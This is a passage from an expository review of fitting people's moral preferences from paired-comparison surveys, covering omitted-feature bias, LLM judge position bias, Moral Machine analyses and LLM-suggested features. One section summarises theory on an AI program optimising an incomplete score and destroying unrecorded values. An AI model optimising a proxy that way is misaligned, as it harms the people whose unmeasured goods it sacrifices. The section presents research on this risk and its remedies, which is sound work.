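In the 50% row, relative age does not predict which patient has children, but the fitted weight is still wrong, at 0.80 instead of 1.

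The younger patient leads by 2 in half of these comparisons and by 0 in the other half, so the average lead is 1. A constant lead of 1 would produce a share of 73.1%, but the average share is 69.0% because the logistic curve flattens at large leads. The same flattening biases pooled fits when people disagree.

Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem. If participants reported the size of the lead on a numerical scale, it would return the average lead in the last column of the table, which is correct at 50%. The omitted feature would only scatter the reports more widely around the fitted line, and linear regression estimates that scatter separately. A logistic fit instead fixes the variance of the noise at 3.29 (Mood, 2010, *Logistic Regression*). When an omitted feature adds to the noise, the model can represent this only by making the weights smaller.

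Mood gives an approximate formula that combines both effects. If w₁ is the true weight on the recorded feature and w₂ the weight on the omitted one, then

fitted weight ≈ (w₁ + w₂γ) × √(3.29/(3.29 + w₂²V))

Here γ is the average change in the omitted feature for each unit of the recorded one, and V is the variance in the omitted feature that the recorded one doesn't explain. The bracket is the bias from correlation, which also occurs in linear regression, and the square root is the shrinkage. In the 75% row, γ is 0.5 and V is 0.75, so the formula gives 1.35, while the exact value is 1.30. In the 50% row, it gives 0.88, while the exact value is 0.80. The formula also understated the shrinkage in Mood's simulations, which used normally distributed features and a true weight of 1. With omitted weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, the average fitted weights were 0.95, 0.84 and 0.61, while the formula predicted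 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67.

The two effects can work against each other. When the younger patient is the parent in 61% of pairs, they almost cancel, so the fitted weight is nearly right by accident. Between 50% and 61%, the fit understates the importance of youth even though the younger patient is more often the parent. A researcher therefore can't infer the direction of the error from the correlation alone. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same point about teenage smoking. Even if a taste for risk increases both drinking and smoking, a model that omits it may understate the effect of drinking on smoking.

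Small omissions do much less harm if the survey is balanced. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, study language models that judge pairs of chatbot responses and often favour whichever response appears first. They prove that ignoring a small position effect can shift the fitted weights in proportion to the effect's size, but the shift is proportional only to the square of that size if every pair appears equally often in both orders. Similarly, in the kidney example, if parenthood had a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the fit would overstate the weight on youth by 5% in the 75% survey but understate it by only 0.2% in the 50% survey.

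### When shrinkage leaves exchange rates intact

Liu and colleagues show that when the recorded leads are small and the omitted influence favours each option equally often, all the weights shrink by nearly the same factor, so exchange rates barely change. The fitted weights are then about 1 − D² times the true ones, where D is the difference between the probabilities of choosing each of two otherwise equal options. For example, a judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity to quality is about 36% of the true value.

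Liu and colleagues tested the formula by first estimating each language model's preference for the first position on one set of questions. They then estimated its sensitivity to quality on another set, once with that preference included in the fit and once without it. Across 15 models, the logarithms of the observed and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99. Including position raised one model's estimated sensitivity from 0.36 to 0.67.

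Exchange rates can also stay unchanged when leads are large, as they do under the squared loss, if the recorded feature differences are normally distributed. Omitting an unrelated feature changes only the curve that turns a recorded lead into a probability, and Li and Duan's proof covers fits with the wrong curve in general, under suitable conditions. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) reports a similar result in simulated friendship networks, where omitting an unrelated feature shrank all the structural coefficients by roughly the same proportion.

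Moral surveys with a few fixed values and strong preferences don't have this protection. Suppose two recorded features have true weights of 1 and 3, and the two options in each comparison differ in just one of them, by one unit. An unrecorded feature also differs by one unit and favours each option equally often.

| Weight on the unrecorded feature | Fitted weight, true value 1 | Fitted weight, true value 3 | Exchange rate |
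|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.61 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.83 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 5.4 |

The unrecorded feature can cancel or reverse a lead of 1 more easily than a lead of 3. The smaller weight therefore shrinks by a larger factor, which makes the more important feature look more dominant than it is.

Shrinkage also makes people harder to compare. Someone who cares about an unrecorded feature has smaller fitted weights than someone who doesn't, even if both give the recorded features the same true weights. The first person then looks less consistent and has less influence when the raw fitted weights are averaged. Liu and colleagues similarly warn against discarding AI judges with low fitted sensitivity, because some of them can recognise quality but are biased towards a position.

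For the same reason, Mood warns against comparing logistic coefficients between groups, or between models with different features. A more stable measure is the *average marginal effect*, the average change in the probability of a choice for each unit of a feature. In one artificial dataset, omitting an unrelated feature cut a coefficient from 1.005 to 0.626 but changed the average marginal effect only from 0.142 to 0.143. Average marginal effects do not correct a distorted exchange rate, though, because the ratio of two of them in a linear model equals the ratio of the weights.

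### One feature that covers two moral cases

A recorded feature may also combine cases that people judge differently. Suppose a self-driving car has to hit one of two pedestrians, one crossing legally and the other illegally. The community thinks crossing illegally should carry a penalty of 2 for an adult and none for a child. The researcher records only whether each pedestrian is crossing legally, and every comparison involves either two adults or two children.

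If 80% of the comparisons involve adults, participants spare the pedestrian crossing legally in 0.8 × 88.1% + 0.2 × 50% = 80.5% of cases, and the fitted penalty for crossing illegally is 1.42. If only 20% involve adults, they do so in 57.6% of cases, and the penalty is 0.31. The community's views are the same in both surveys, and neither penalty is right for adults or for children. The fitted penalties are also lower than the average true penalties of 1.6 and 0.4, again because of the curve. The projection theorem of Pukdee and colleagues covers this case, since the best-fitting weights depend on which comparisons the researcher includes.

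The wrong penalty can reverse decisions. Suppose another feature, with a correct weight of 1, favours the pedestrian crossing illegally. If both pedestrians are adults, the community would spare the one crossing legally, because the penalty of 2 is larger than 1. If both are children, it would spare the one crossing illegally. With a penalty of 1.42, the model always spares the pedestrian crossing legally, so it is wrong about every pair of children. With a penalty of 0.31, it always spares the one crossing illegally, so it is wrong about every pair of adults. Weights from the survey with 80% adults would therefore give the wrong answer in 20% of such decisions if later cases had the same mix, but in 80% of them if only 20% of later cases involved adults.

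Some of these errors remain whatever weights the model uses. If an adult and a child are both crossing illegally, the two options have identical recorded features, so every linear model gives them the same score. If the community otherwise values adults and children equally, the child's score should be higher by 2 and participants would spare the child 88.1% of the time, but the model predicts 50%. A neural network with the same inputs would have the same limitation.

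### More data and new cases

Collecting more answers to the same questions makes the wrong weight look more certain. In the 75% kidney survey, 100 comparisons would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.82 to 1.78, which contains the true weight of 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the interval would be about 1.25 to 1.35, which excludes it.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where judges were also influenced by position, length and whether a response came from their own model family. When the fit ignored these influences, its 95% intervals for the chance that one chatbot beats another contained the true value only 55.3% of the time with 1,000 judgements and 36.3% with 10,000. Simulations in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) also show that the bias in estimated strengths grows as the model omits more features.

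The weights may still work well for cases like those in the survey. If the younger patient is the parent in 75% of later cases, a weight of 1.30 on youth predicts choices better than the true weight of 1, because it captures part of the effect of parenthood. At a hospital where the younger patient is the parent in only 25% of cases, the best-fitting weight on youth is 0.39. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow for such differences by defining the mix of training comparisons separately from the mix of later decisions. Researchers can reweight the survey to match a known new mix only if they have information about what the survey didn't record. Even then, the resulting weight doesn't measure how much people care about youth.

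### How to find what is missing

The simplest test for a missing distinction is to ask participants to choose between options that have the same recorded features but different full descriptions. The model predicts an even split, so a clear preference for one option shows that the features leave something out. For example, if the model records only whether people are crossing legally, a clear preference between an adult and a child who are both crossing illegally would show that legality isn't enough.

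Repeating questions provides a more general check, because an omitted feature affects the same comparison in the same way each time. In the 50% kidney survey, the fitted model predicts that participants will repeat their answer in 57.3% of comparisons, but they actually do so in 64.5%. The predicted and actual figures are 66.3% and 71.8% in the 75% survey, and 68.6% and 73.2% in the survey with 80% adults. The extra consistency suggests that participants are responding to something the model lacks, but doesn't identify what. Participants who remember their earlier answers would produce the same pattern, so the repeats should be well separated.

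Once the researcher has a candidate feature, the way in which the other weights change after adding it is informative.

| Problem | What to try | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The omitted feature goes along with a recorded one | Add it, or vary the recorded feature while holding it fixed | The recorded feature's weight changes, often falling |
| The omitted feature is unrelated to the recorded ones | Add it to the same fit | The other weights all rise |
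| One feature covers two cases | Fit the cases separately, or add an interaction | The feature has a different weight in each case |

Mood explains that if a weight moves towards zero when the researcher adds a feature, the two features must be related, because reducing the noise can only make weights larger. A rise is harder to interpret, and an unchanged weight doesn't prove that the new feature is irrelevant. In the 61% kidney survey, for example, adding parenthood would barely change the weight on youth.

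Log loss on held-out judgements is a better guide than accuracy. In the 50% survey, recording parenthood lowers the expected log loss from 0.619 to 0.529. Accuracy stays at 69.0% because the new feature only turns some confident predictions into ties and makes others more confident. Liu and colleagues found that adding each judge's preference for a position reduced held-out log loss by 14 to 23% on four real datasets of chatbot comparisons.

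These tests require someone to think of the missing feature. Interviews, written explanations, and the comparisons that the model predicts worst can all suggest candidates.

### What extra features and interactions cost

Adding a missing feature can require few extra comparisons if it often varies independently of the others. In the 75% kidney survey, fitting both features takes only about 21% more comparisons than fitting youth alone to estimate the weight on youth equally precisely. If the younger patient is the parent in 95% of comparisons, fitting both takes about 2.7 times as many as fitting youth alone, because few comparisons separate the effects of youth and parenthood.

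Splitting one feature into two cases takes more comparisons when one case is rare. In the survey with 80% adults, about 160 comparisons are enough to estimate the combined penalty for crossing illegally with a standard error of 0.2. Estimating the penalty for children alone with the same precision takes 100 comparisons that involve children, so 500 in total. A researcher who chooses the mix of adults and children can estimate both penalties this precisely with about 340 comparisons.

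The number of comparisons needed rises quickly if the researcher doesn't know which interactions matter. Under the error bound of Ge and colleagues, adding all 253 pairwise interactions to a model with 23 features would require about 11 times as many comparisons, other things being equal. It is usually better to choose a few interactions, such as the one between legality and age, on moral grounds and design comparisons to test them.

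More features don't help if the comparisons can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues give an example with two model families, each containing one judge and one candidate. If both judges are indifferent between the candidates, the candidates may be equally good. Or one may be better, but its own family's judge is biased against it and the other judge is biased in favour of its own family's candidate. Both explanations predict the same answers, but a judge from a third family could distinguish them. A survey could face the same problem if participants from two towns judge charities from those towns, and participants from elsewhere could help resolve it.

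### When a program optimises an incomplete score

An omitted feature can do more harm when a program uses the score to change the world than when it uses the score to choose between two existing patients. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a model in which people value several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between those features, and the program's score includes only some of them.

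They prove that if the program settles on a final state, every omitted feature must be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the program could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase a recorded feature, and get a higher score.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the last two at 7, for a total of 16, and the program's score includes only revenue and engagement. If the program increases these two equally by reducing the other two equally, the total first rises to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show that the total has started to fall.

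Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify when the harm has no limit. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. This roughly means that no feature can increase or decrease forever without the state becoming infeasible or its utility falling below that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete score will eventually reduce utility to any chosen level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough.

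In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because omitted features may have a floor. Suppose happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, neither can be negative, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A program that maximises only happiness ends with a total value of about 4.25, which is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), with a total of 6, but better than one of (2, 2), with a total of 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, even though optimising an incomplete score can clearly do harm under such a function.

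Neth proposes a simpler condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when at least one omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, optimising the score must eventually make things worse than they are now. For a set of community weights, researchers can check the condition by asking people whether they would accept losing all of some unrecorded good in return for the best possible result on the recorded ones.

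Including every feature doesn't remove the risk if the exchange rates are wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove that maximizing a score that increases with every relevant feature can still lead to any outcome on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where improving one feature requires giving up some of another. In their example, a restaurant's program uses a score that rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it sacrifices all satisfaction to serve more meals. The theorem proves that such scores exist but doesn't show that a survey is likely to produce one. The harm depends on the available trade-offs and is small if people consider every outcome on the frontier acceptable.

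Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The program can keep all omitted features at their current values, so that any gain in a score that correctly values the recorded features is a real gain. Or people can update the score regularly, so that it always includes the features that currently matter most for the resources they use. Neth objects that both remedies require information that is missing by assumption, because people would have to monitor features they can't measure and know how much each one matters.

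A less demanding option is to limit how far the program can go. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, even a score with little information about people's true goals can improve on the status quo if the program's capabilities are limited enough. Neth suggests stopping the optimisation when things get worse overall. People would need to judge whether things are getting better or worse, but would not need to measure every feature. For an allocation policy, researchers could show people full descriptions of the results before and after each small change, including effects the score omits, and ask which they prefer.

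## Finding missing distinctions in the Moral Machine data

A large dataset can show where to look for missing features, though someone still has to think of a feature before any test can confirm it. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) fitted a linear model to Moral Machine answers, trained a neural network on the same inputs, and studied the dilemmas where their predictions differed. They then added features to the linear model until it predicted about as well as the network, and ran new experiments to check three of the effects they found.

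### The linear model and the network

Agrawal and colleagues used the 15,226,477 answers to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their first linear model has a weight for each of the twenty character types. Their second ignores the characters and has two rules, a penalty for a group that the car can save only by swerving and a penalty for a group that is crossing illegally. The third, the Hybrid, combines all 22 weights.

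A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple nonlinear units, so it can learn that the importance of one feature depends on another without anyone specifying the interaction. This one had over 3,000 parameters and 42 inputs, which gave the number of each character type on each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. The researchers tested all the models on dilemmas absent from the training data.

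The linear models predicted better than the network when there was little data. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the network overtook them at around 100,000 answers.

### Why disagreement with a network can be a better guide

Listing a model's largest *residuals*, the gaps between the predicted and observed shares of people who choose an option, is an unreliable way to find its mistakes. In a large set of dilemmas, some observed shares will be far from the true shares by chance, and these will produce the largest residuals.

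Let f be the true share for a dilemma, g the linear model's prediction and h the network's. The observed share y is f plus random noise with variance σ². Agrawal and colleagues compare two averages:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

average of (h − g)² = average of (f − g)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(h − f) + average of (h − f)²

The researcher wants to know f − g, the linear model's true error. The first line adds noise to it, and the second adds two terms that depend on the network's error. The paper concludes that the network is the better guide when those two terms add up to less than σ². In a simulation with a known curve, gaps from the network tracked the true errors better once the network's error had fallen below the noise.

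This condition isn't quite sufficient, because the network's errors also have to be largely unrelated to the linear model's. If the network had learned exactly the same errors, h would equal g and the second average would be zero. The condition would hold, but the two models would never disagree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal any missing distinctions.

The noise also varies between dilemmas, because some have more answers than others. If the true share is 70%, the standard error of the observed share is 9 percentage points with 25 answers and 0.9 points with 2,500. A network that is typically off by 4 points is therefore more reliable than the observed share only when a dilemma has fewer than about 130 answers.

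Even so, the network was useful for dilemmas with hundreds of answers, because some of the data looked faulty. In the dilemma with the largest residual, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car hit the people. The linear model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, and in 44 similar dilemmas the observed share was between 11.3% and 25.5%. Agrawal and colleagues call this noise, but sampling error with 649 answers is at most about 2 points. A recording fault or one person answering repeatedly seems more likely.

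Adding features doesn't remove residuals like this one. Four of the five largest gaps between the linear model and the data in the second round were still among the five largest in the fourth.

### The first failure

The largest disagreements with the network had a common pattern. A person was crossing illegally in the car's path, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one such dilemma, the Hybrid model predicted that 69.9% of participants would let the car hit the person. Only 30.1% did, and the network predicted 27.2%. The earlier version describes similar cases in words:

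| Person crossing illegally, in the car's path | Animal crossing legally | Participants who saved the person | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% |
| Baby in a stroller | Cat | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% |
| Male doctor | Dog | 68.8% | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| Man | Cat | 69.2% | 30.8% | 73.4% |
| Old woman | Cat | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% |

For the pregnant woman, the predicted share of 41.1% corresponds to a lead of −0.36, because the combined penalties for swerving and crossing illegally outweigh her advantage over the cat. The observed share requires a lead of +1.26. Increasing her weight by 1.6 would correct this prediction but exaggerate her advantage over other people, and reducing the penalties would make predictions less accurate for dilemmas between two groups of people.

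Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a feature that favours the people whenever one side contains only people and the other only animals. A group's score now depends on what it is compared with, so this is no longer strictly a linear utility model, and its preferences could in principle form a cycle.

The new features also change what the old weights mean. In the final model, most of the preference for people has moved into the humans-versus-animals feature, which has a weight of 1.034. The character weights for a man and a dog are 0.339 and 0.333, so someone who read only those would wrongly conclude that the community values the two almost equally.

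### Four rounds of new features

A second group of errors involved age. When the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy, 88.7% of participants saved the boy, but the linear model in the earlier version predicted 58.3%. The researchers recognised both patterns as contrasts that the designers of Moral Machine had built into the dilemmas without telling participants. In the first round they added all six contrasts: humans against animals, old against young, more people against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high against low status.

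The second round added contrasts the designers had not planned, such as pregnant women or doctors against other people, and divided age into finer groups. The third and fourth rounds combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's lane.

| Model | Accuracy | Approximate log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules only | 0.630 | 0.65 |
| Character weights only | 0.719 | 0.58 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.53 |
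| After round 1 | 0.760 | 0.51 |
| After round 2 | 0.764 | 0.51 |
| After round 3 | 0.764 | 0.50 |
| After round 4 | 0.768 | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.50 |
| Empirical upper bound | 0.804 | not reported |

The log loss here is half the paper's normalised Akaike information criterion. That criterion adds a penalty for extra parameters, which is negligible with millions of answers.

The first round corrected errors of around 40 percentage points on whether to save a person or an animal, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The dilemma with the 69.9% prediction had 2,541 answers, and predicting the majority's choice there adds about 1,010 correct predictions, which raises overall accuracy by 0.007 points. Raising it by 0.4 points would take about 60 such dilemmas.

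Some corrections don't affect accuracy. In the second round, the model predicted that 86.9% of participants would make a choice that 60.0% made. It had already predicted the majority choice, so correcting the percentage would not change its accuracy. In the fourth round, the linear model's accuracy was within half a point of the network's, but it predicted 56.0% in a dilemma where the observed share was 26.9%. A researcher who cares about particular moral questions should therefore report the largest errors as well as an average.

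The upper bound comes from predicting the majority answer to each dilemma, with the majority calculated from the same answers being predicted. This prediction is always correct for a dilemma shown to only one person, so the real ceiling is probably below 0.804.

For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues tried an automatic method. They began with 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way interactions, and repeatedly removed those whose weights might be zero. After 14 rounds, 181 features remained and the accuracy was 0.758, slightly worse than the linear model's after its first round. The method could not find the humans-versus-animals feature because whether a side contains only people depends on all the character counts together, not on two or three of them.

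The paper describes the final model as entirely interpretable, but the model has 211 weights and many overlapping features, so its predictions are easier to interpret than any single weight. For example, apart from rounding, the humans-versus-animals weight equals the weight for the car heading towards the humans (0.828) minus the weight for the car heading towards the animals (−0.207). The same relationship holds for the other contrasts, as would happen if an L2 penalty had divided one effect among redundant features.

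### Criminals against animals

Features found by searching residuals may reflect chance patterns in the data, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered three experiments. They recruited 2,086 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 28 dilemmas, of which 14 tested the three effects and five checked attention. The researchers excluded anyone who twice chose to kill everyone when they could have saved everyone.

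The humans-versus-animals feature made the model overestimate how often people would save a criminal rather than an animal, so the researchers added a separate feature for criminals. The first experiment followed up on this problem by asking participants to choose between a dog and either a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 63 to 78% of the time, depending on the signal and the car's lane. This was 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved the other people in the same situation, and all 18 differences were statistically significant. In the original Moral Machine data, the differences were 22 to 35 points.

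Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation, in which people deny criminals a protection they give to other humans. The experiment alone doesn't show this, because a linear model that gives criminals a low weight also predicts that they will do worse against dogs. Testing the interpretation requires comparing a criminal with another person. With no crossing signal and the human in the car's path, participants saved an ordinary man over a dog 85% of the time and a criminal over a dog 68% of the time. These leads are 1.73 and 0.75 in log-odds, so a linear model predicts that the man would lead the criminal by 0.98 and be saved about 73% of the time, other things being equal. If participants saved the man less often than that, criminals would be doing worse against dogs than their weight explains.

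### The cancellation test

The second discovery concerned children who cross illegally. Participants chose between a child and an old person, or between the same two with an adult added to each side. In a linear model, the added adult cancels out:

(child + adult) − (old person + adult) = child − old person

The two versions should therefore produce the same choices. This is the *cancellation test*: add the same thing to both options and see whether people's choices change. In the Moral Machine data for male characters, the shares who saved the child's side were:

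| Child's side is crossing | Car heading for | Without the adults | With an adult on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally | Child's side | 88% | 88% |
| No signal | Child's side | 83% | 80% |
| Illegally | Child's side | 64% | 52% |
| Legally | Old person's side | 93% | 93% |
| No signal | Old person's side | 93% | 92% |
| Illegally | Old person's side | 72% | 60% |

Adding the adults made little difference unless the child's side was crossing illegally. In that case, support for the child's side fell by 12 points. The results for female characters were similar. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the rule unknowingly but hold an accompanying adult responsible. The penalty for crossing illegally then depends on who is crossing, and a model with a single penalty treats these cases alike.

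The cancellation test needs no fitted weights, and it doesn't depend on whether the noise is logistic or normal. It also works when people disagree, because the adult cancels out for every participant with a linear utility. If all participants have one, the overall share stays the same, provided that similar people answer both versions. Adding characters could make a dilemma harder and push answers towards 50%, but the legal crossings provide a check on that, and their shares hardly changed.

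The preregistered experiment gave weaker evidence. For children crossing illegally, the two versions differed by 5 to 8 points, and three of the four differences were significant. One of the eight comparisons where the researchers expected no difference also showed a significant one. Each dilemma had 489 answers, enough to detect a 12-point difference reliably, but detecting a 7-point difference with the same power would have required about 1,150 answers per version.

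The published table and text also disagree. In the table, adding the adults raised support for children crossing illegally, for example from 64% to 71%, but according to the text, adding them lowered support, as in the Moral Machine data. The table's column labels are probably swapped. If they are correct, the experiment found the opposite effect to the one in the Moral Machine data.

The same test is easy to add to other surveys. In a kidney survey, it could check whether people judge a choice between 25 and 20 extra years of life the same way as a choice between 5 and 0.

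### Ambiguous signals

Agrawal and colleagues' third discovery involved dilemmas with no crossing signal. If participants treat a missing signal as equally likely to mean legal or illegal crossing, we might expect them to save a pedestrian at a rate halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. This was roughly true for women and athletes in the car's path, but not for men and large people.

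| Person in the car's path | Moral Machine, no signal | Moral Machine, halfway rate | Experiment, no signal | Experiment, halfway rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, against a woman | 19% | 39% | 14% | 25% |
| Woman, against a man | 51% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Large man, against an athlete | 18% | 37% | 15% | 27% |
| Male athlete, against a large man | 45% | 47% | 44% | 46% |

In the experiment, all four expected gaps were significant, and the other four comparisons showed no gap, as expected. The paper suggests that the gaps come from motivated reasoning, in which participants assume that the person they would rather not save is probably crossing illegally.

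Part of this pattern would appear even if people judged by a linear utility, because the probability of being saved does not change linearly with the lead. Suppose a signal moves the lead by 1.1 in either direction, about the size of its weight in the final model. A man saved 14% of the time without a signal would then be saved 33% of the time when crossing legally and 5% when crossing illegally. The average is 19%, which accounts for about half of the experiment's 11-point gap. For someone saved 55% of the time, the average would be 54%, leaving almost no gap. In the Moral Machine data, this effect explains only about a quarter of the 20-point gap for men. A cleaner test would compare leads instead of probabilities.

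### What the procedure can miss or invent

A network can only find combinations of the features it receives, so comparing its predictions with the linear model's can't reveal anything the survey didn't record.

Pooled data can also show interactions that no individual participant has. Suppose half of a community puts a penalty of 4 on crossing illegally and the other half puts none, while everyone gives a person 3 more units than a dog. If two people differ only in whether they are crossing legally, participants save the one crossing illegally 25.9% of the time, a lead of −1.05. When there is no crossing signal, they save a person over a dog 95.3% of the time, a lead of 3. Adding these leads predicts that they save a person crossing illegally over a dog crossing legally 87.5% of the time, but the true share is 61.1%.

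Everyone adds up the same features in every dilemma, and the gap comes entirely from mixing two groups. But a good network would learn the 61.1%, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that people judge illegal crossing more harshly when an animal is involved. Fitting each person separately would avoid this mistake, but typical visitors gave too few answers. The cancellation test is a better safeguard because this kind of disagreement between groups doesn't affect it.

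The network's predictions matched the observed shares well on average, but individual predictions can still be wrong. In one second-round dilemma, the network predicted 68.0% and the linear model 79.1%, while the observed share among 1,113 participants was 28.8%. Either the data were faulty or both models had missed something important, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement.

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, found a more basic error in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that they trained on Moral Machine data. It reached 77% accuracy, but swapping the positions of the two groups did not exactly reverse its predictions, so they averaged its predictions for both orders. The network of Agrawal and colleagues also had no built-in rule that a girl on the left counts the same as a girl on the right.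 Some of its disagreements with a linear model could come from this flaw, and averaging the two orders before examining residuals would remove it.

Finally, a person had to look through the disagreements and name each new feature. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because researchers can reject patterns that make no psychological sense. It also means two teams could find different features in the same disagreements.

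### Using language models to suggest features

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the search through residuals in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*. Their reference model was Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in many psychology experiments. They gave a second language model the code of a simple model and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the simple model did, and asked it to improve the code. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, researchers had used Centaur in a similar way but made the final revisions themselves.

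Participants in the automated study chose between products rated by four experts. After five revisions, the average Akaike information criterion (lower is better) was 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The best of 30 runs scored 71.7, though selecting the best run on the same data makes it look better than it is. Many of the revised models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, a plausible and readable change. Moral dilemmas may be harder because the important features are less obvious than four expert ratings.

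Models written this way can predict well for bad reasons. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write models of planning, learning and memory tasks. They automatically rejected any model that used a participant's current or later answers to predict the current one. Without this check, the models tended to break the rules of the task, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate psychological measures. The researchers also asked the language model to remove parameters that were strongly correlated with others or hardly varied between people, which would be useful for a model with 211 overlapping weights.

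Other methods extract features from the full text of the options, so they can find distinctions that nobody recorded. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, asked a language model to describe how two texts differ, for many pairs, and grouped the descriptions into shared features. If Δ is the difference between two texts on a feature, their model assumes that

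P(the language model mentions the feature) = F(ln(e^Δ + e^−Δ) + γ)

P(it says the first text has more of it, once mentioned) = F(Δ + β)

Here F is the logistic function, γ is how readily the language model mentions the feature, and β is its bias towards the text it reads first. With γ = −2, the model would mention a feature 21% of the time if the texts are equal on it, and 73% of the time if they differ by 3 units. So when the model doesn't mention a feature, that is evidence that the texts are similar on it. On 200 artificial cover letters with 16 relevant hidden features, the method found all 16, while a language model asked to read many letters at once missed some and merged others. The method finds features on which texts differ, but people's choices are still needed to determine which ones matter morally.

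*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested such features on moral choices. A language model listed reasons for choosing each option in everyday dilemmas and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. Among 153 people who each made 20 choices, a linear model using these dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than one using ten random combinations of the text's numerical features. Random combinations are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did better on moral dilemmas than the ten combinations that captured the most variation in the texts.

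In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 300 short scenarios from 101 people, who could blame, support or stay neutral about an action. A language model extracted yes-or-no features, such as whether a patient had given explicit consent to euthanasia, and a second step learned their weights. The resulting models matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time. Language models asked directly matched it about 30% of the time, no better than guessing among the three answers. The results varied considerably from run to run, mainly because some runs produced less informative features.

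Researchers who already have a model need features that explain what it misses. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects text features while taking the known ones into account, then has a language model describe each selected feature. For a kidney survey, the known features could be life-years and waiting time, and the search would favour anything else in the patient descriptions that predicted people's choices.

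A convincing description doesn't show that a feature is real. When Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas repeated their study with films, one group could accept or reject the model's statements about their tastes. Participants preferred the summaries that used this feedback, but the feedback didn't improve predictions of their choices. Researchers should therefore test a suggested moral feature with new comparisons, as Agrawal and colleagues did, even if participants say it describes them well.

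## When people do not judge by adding up features

Even if a survey records every feature that participants care about, the estimated weights can be misleading, because people may not add the features up. Some stop counting a feature once it passes a threshold, and some look at a second feature only when the first leaves them undecided. Others care about the pattern of decisions across many cases, which a single comparison can't show.

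### What people say about their own decisions

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. They explained their choices in three comparisons, then rated how well each of five strategies matched the way they had decided.

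Half of them used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of these explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard at the start of the interview that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Seven ignored small differences even in features they considered relevant. One of them dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on life expectancy instead.

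A feature's importance could also depend on the rest of the comparison. Two participants said child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A third participant gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were more alike in other ways.

When the relevant features favored different patients, eight participants decided by a single feature, while four gave each patient points. The points method is close to a linear utility, and many participants chose "assign weights to the features and add them up" as the best description of their method. But when the interviewer asked for the weights, they could only say which features mattered more. A fitted exchange rate of 2.0 is therefore more precise than anything these participants could report.

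Self-reports can mislead, because some participants described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had just decided, and people can be wrong about their own reasoning. The interviews are more useful as a source of rules to test than as proof that people follow them.

### Thresholds

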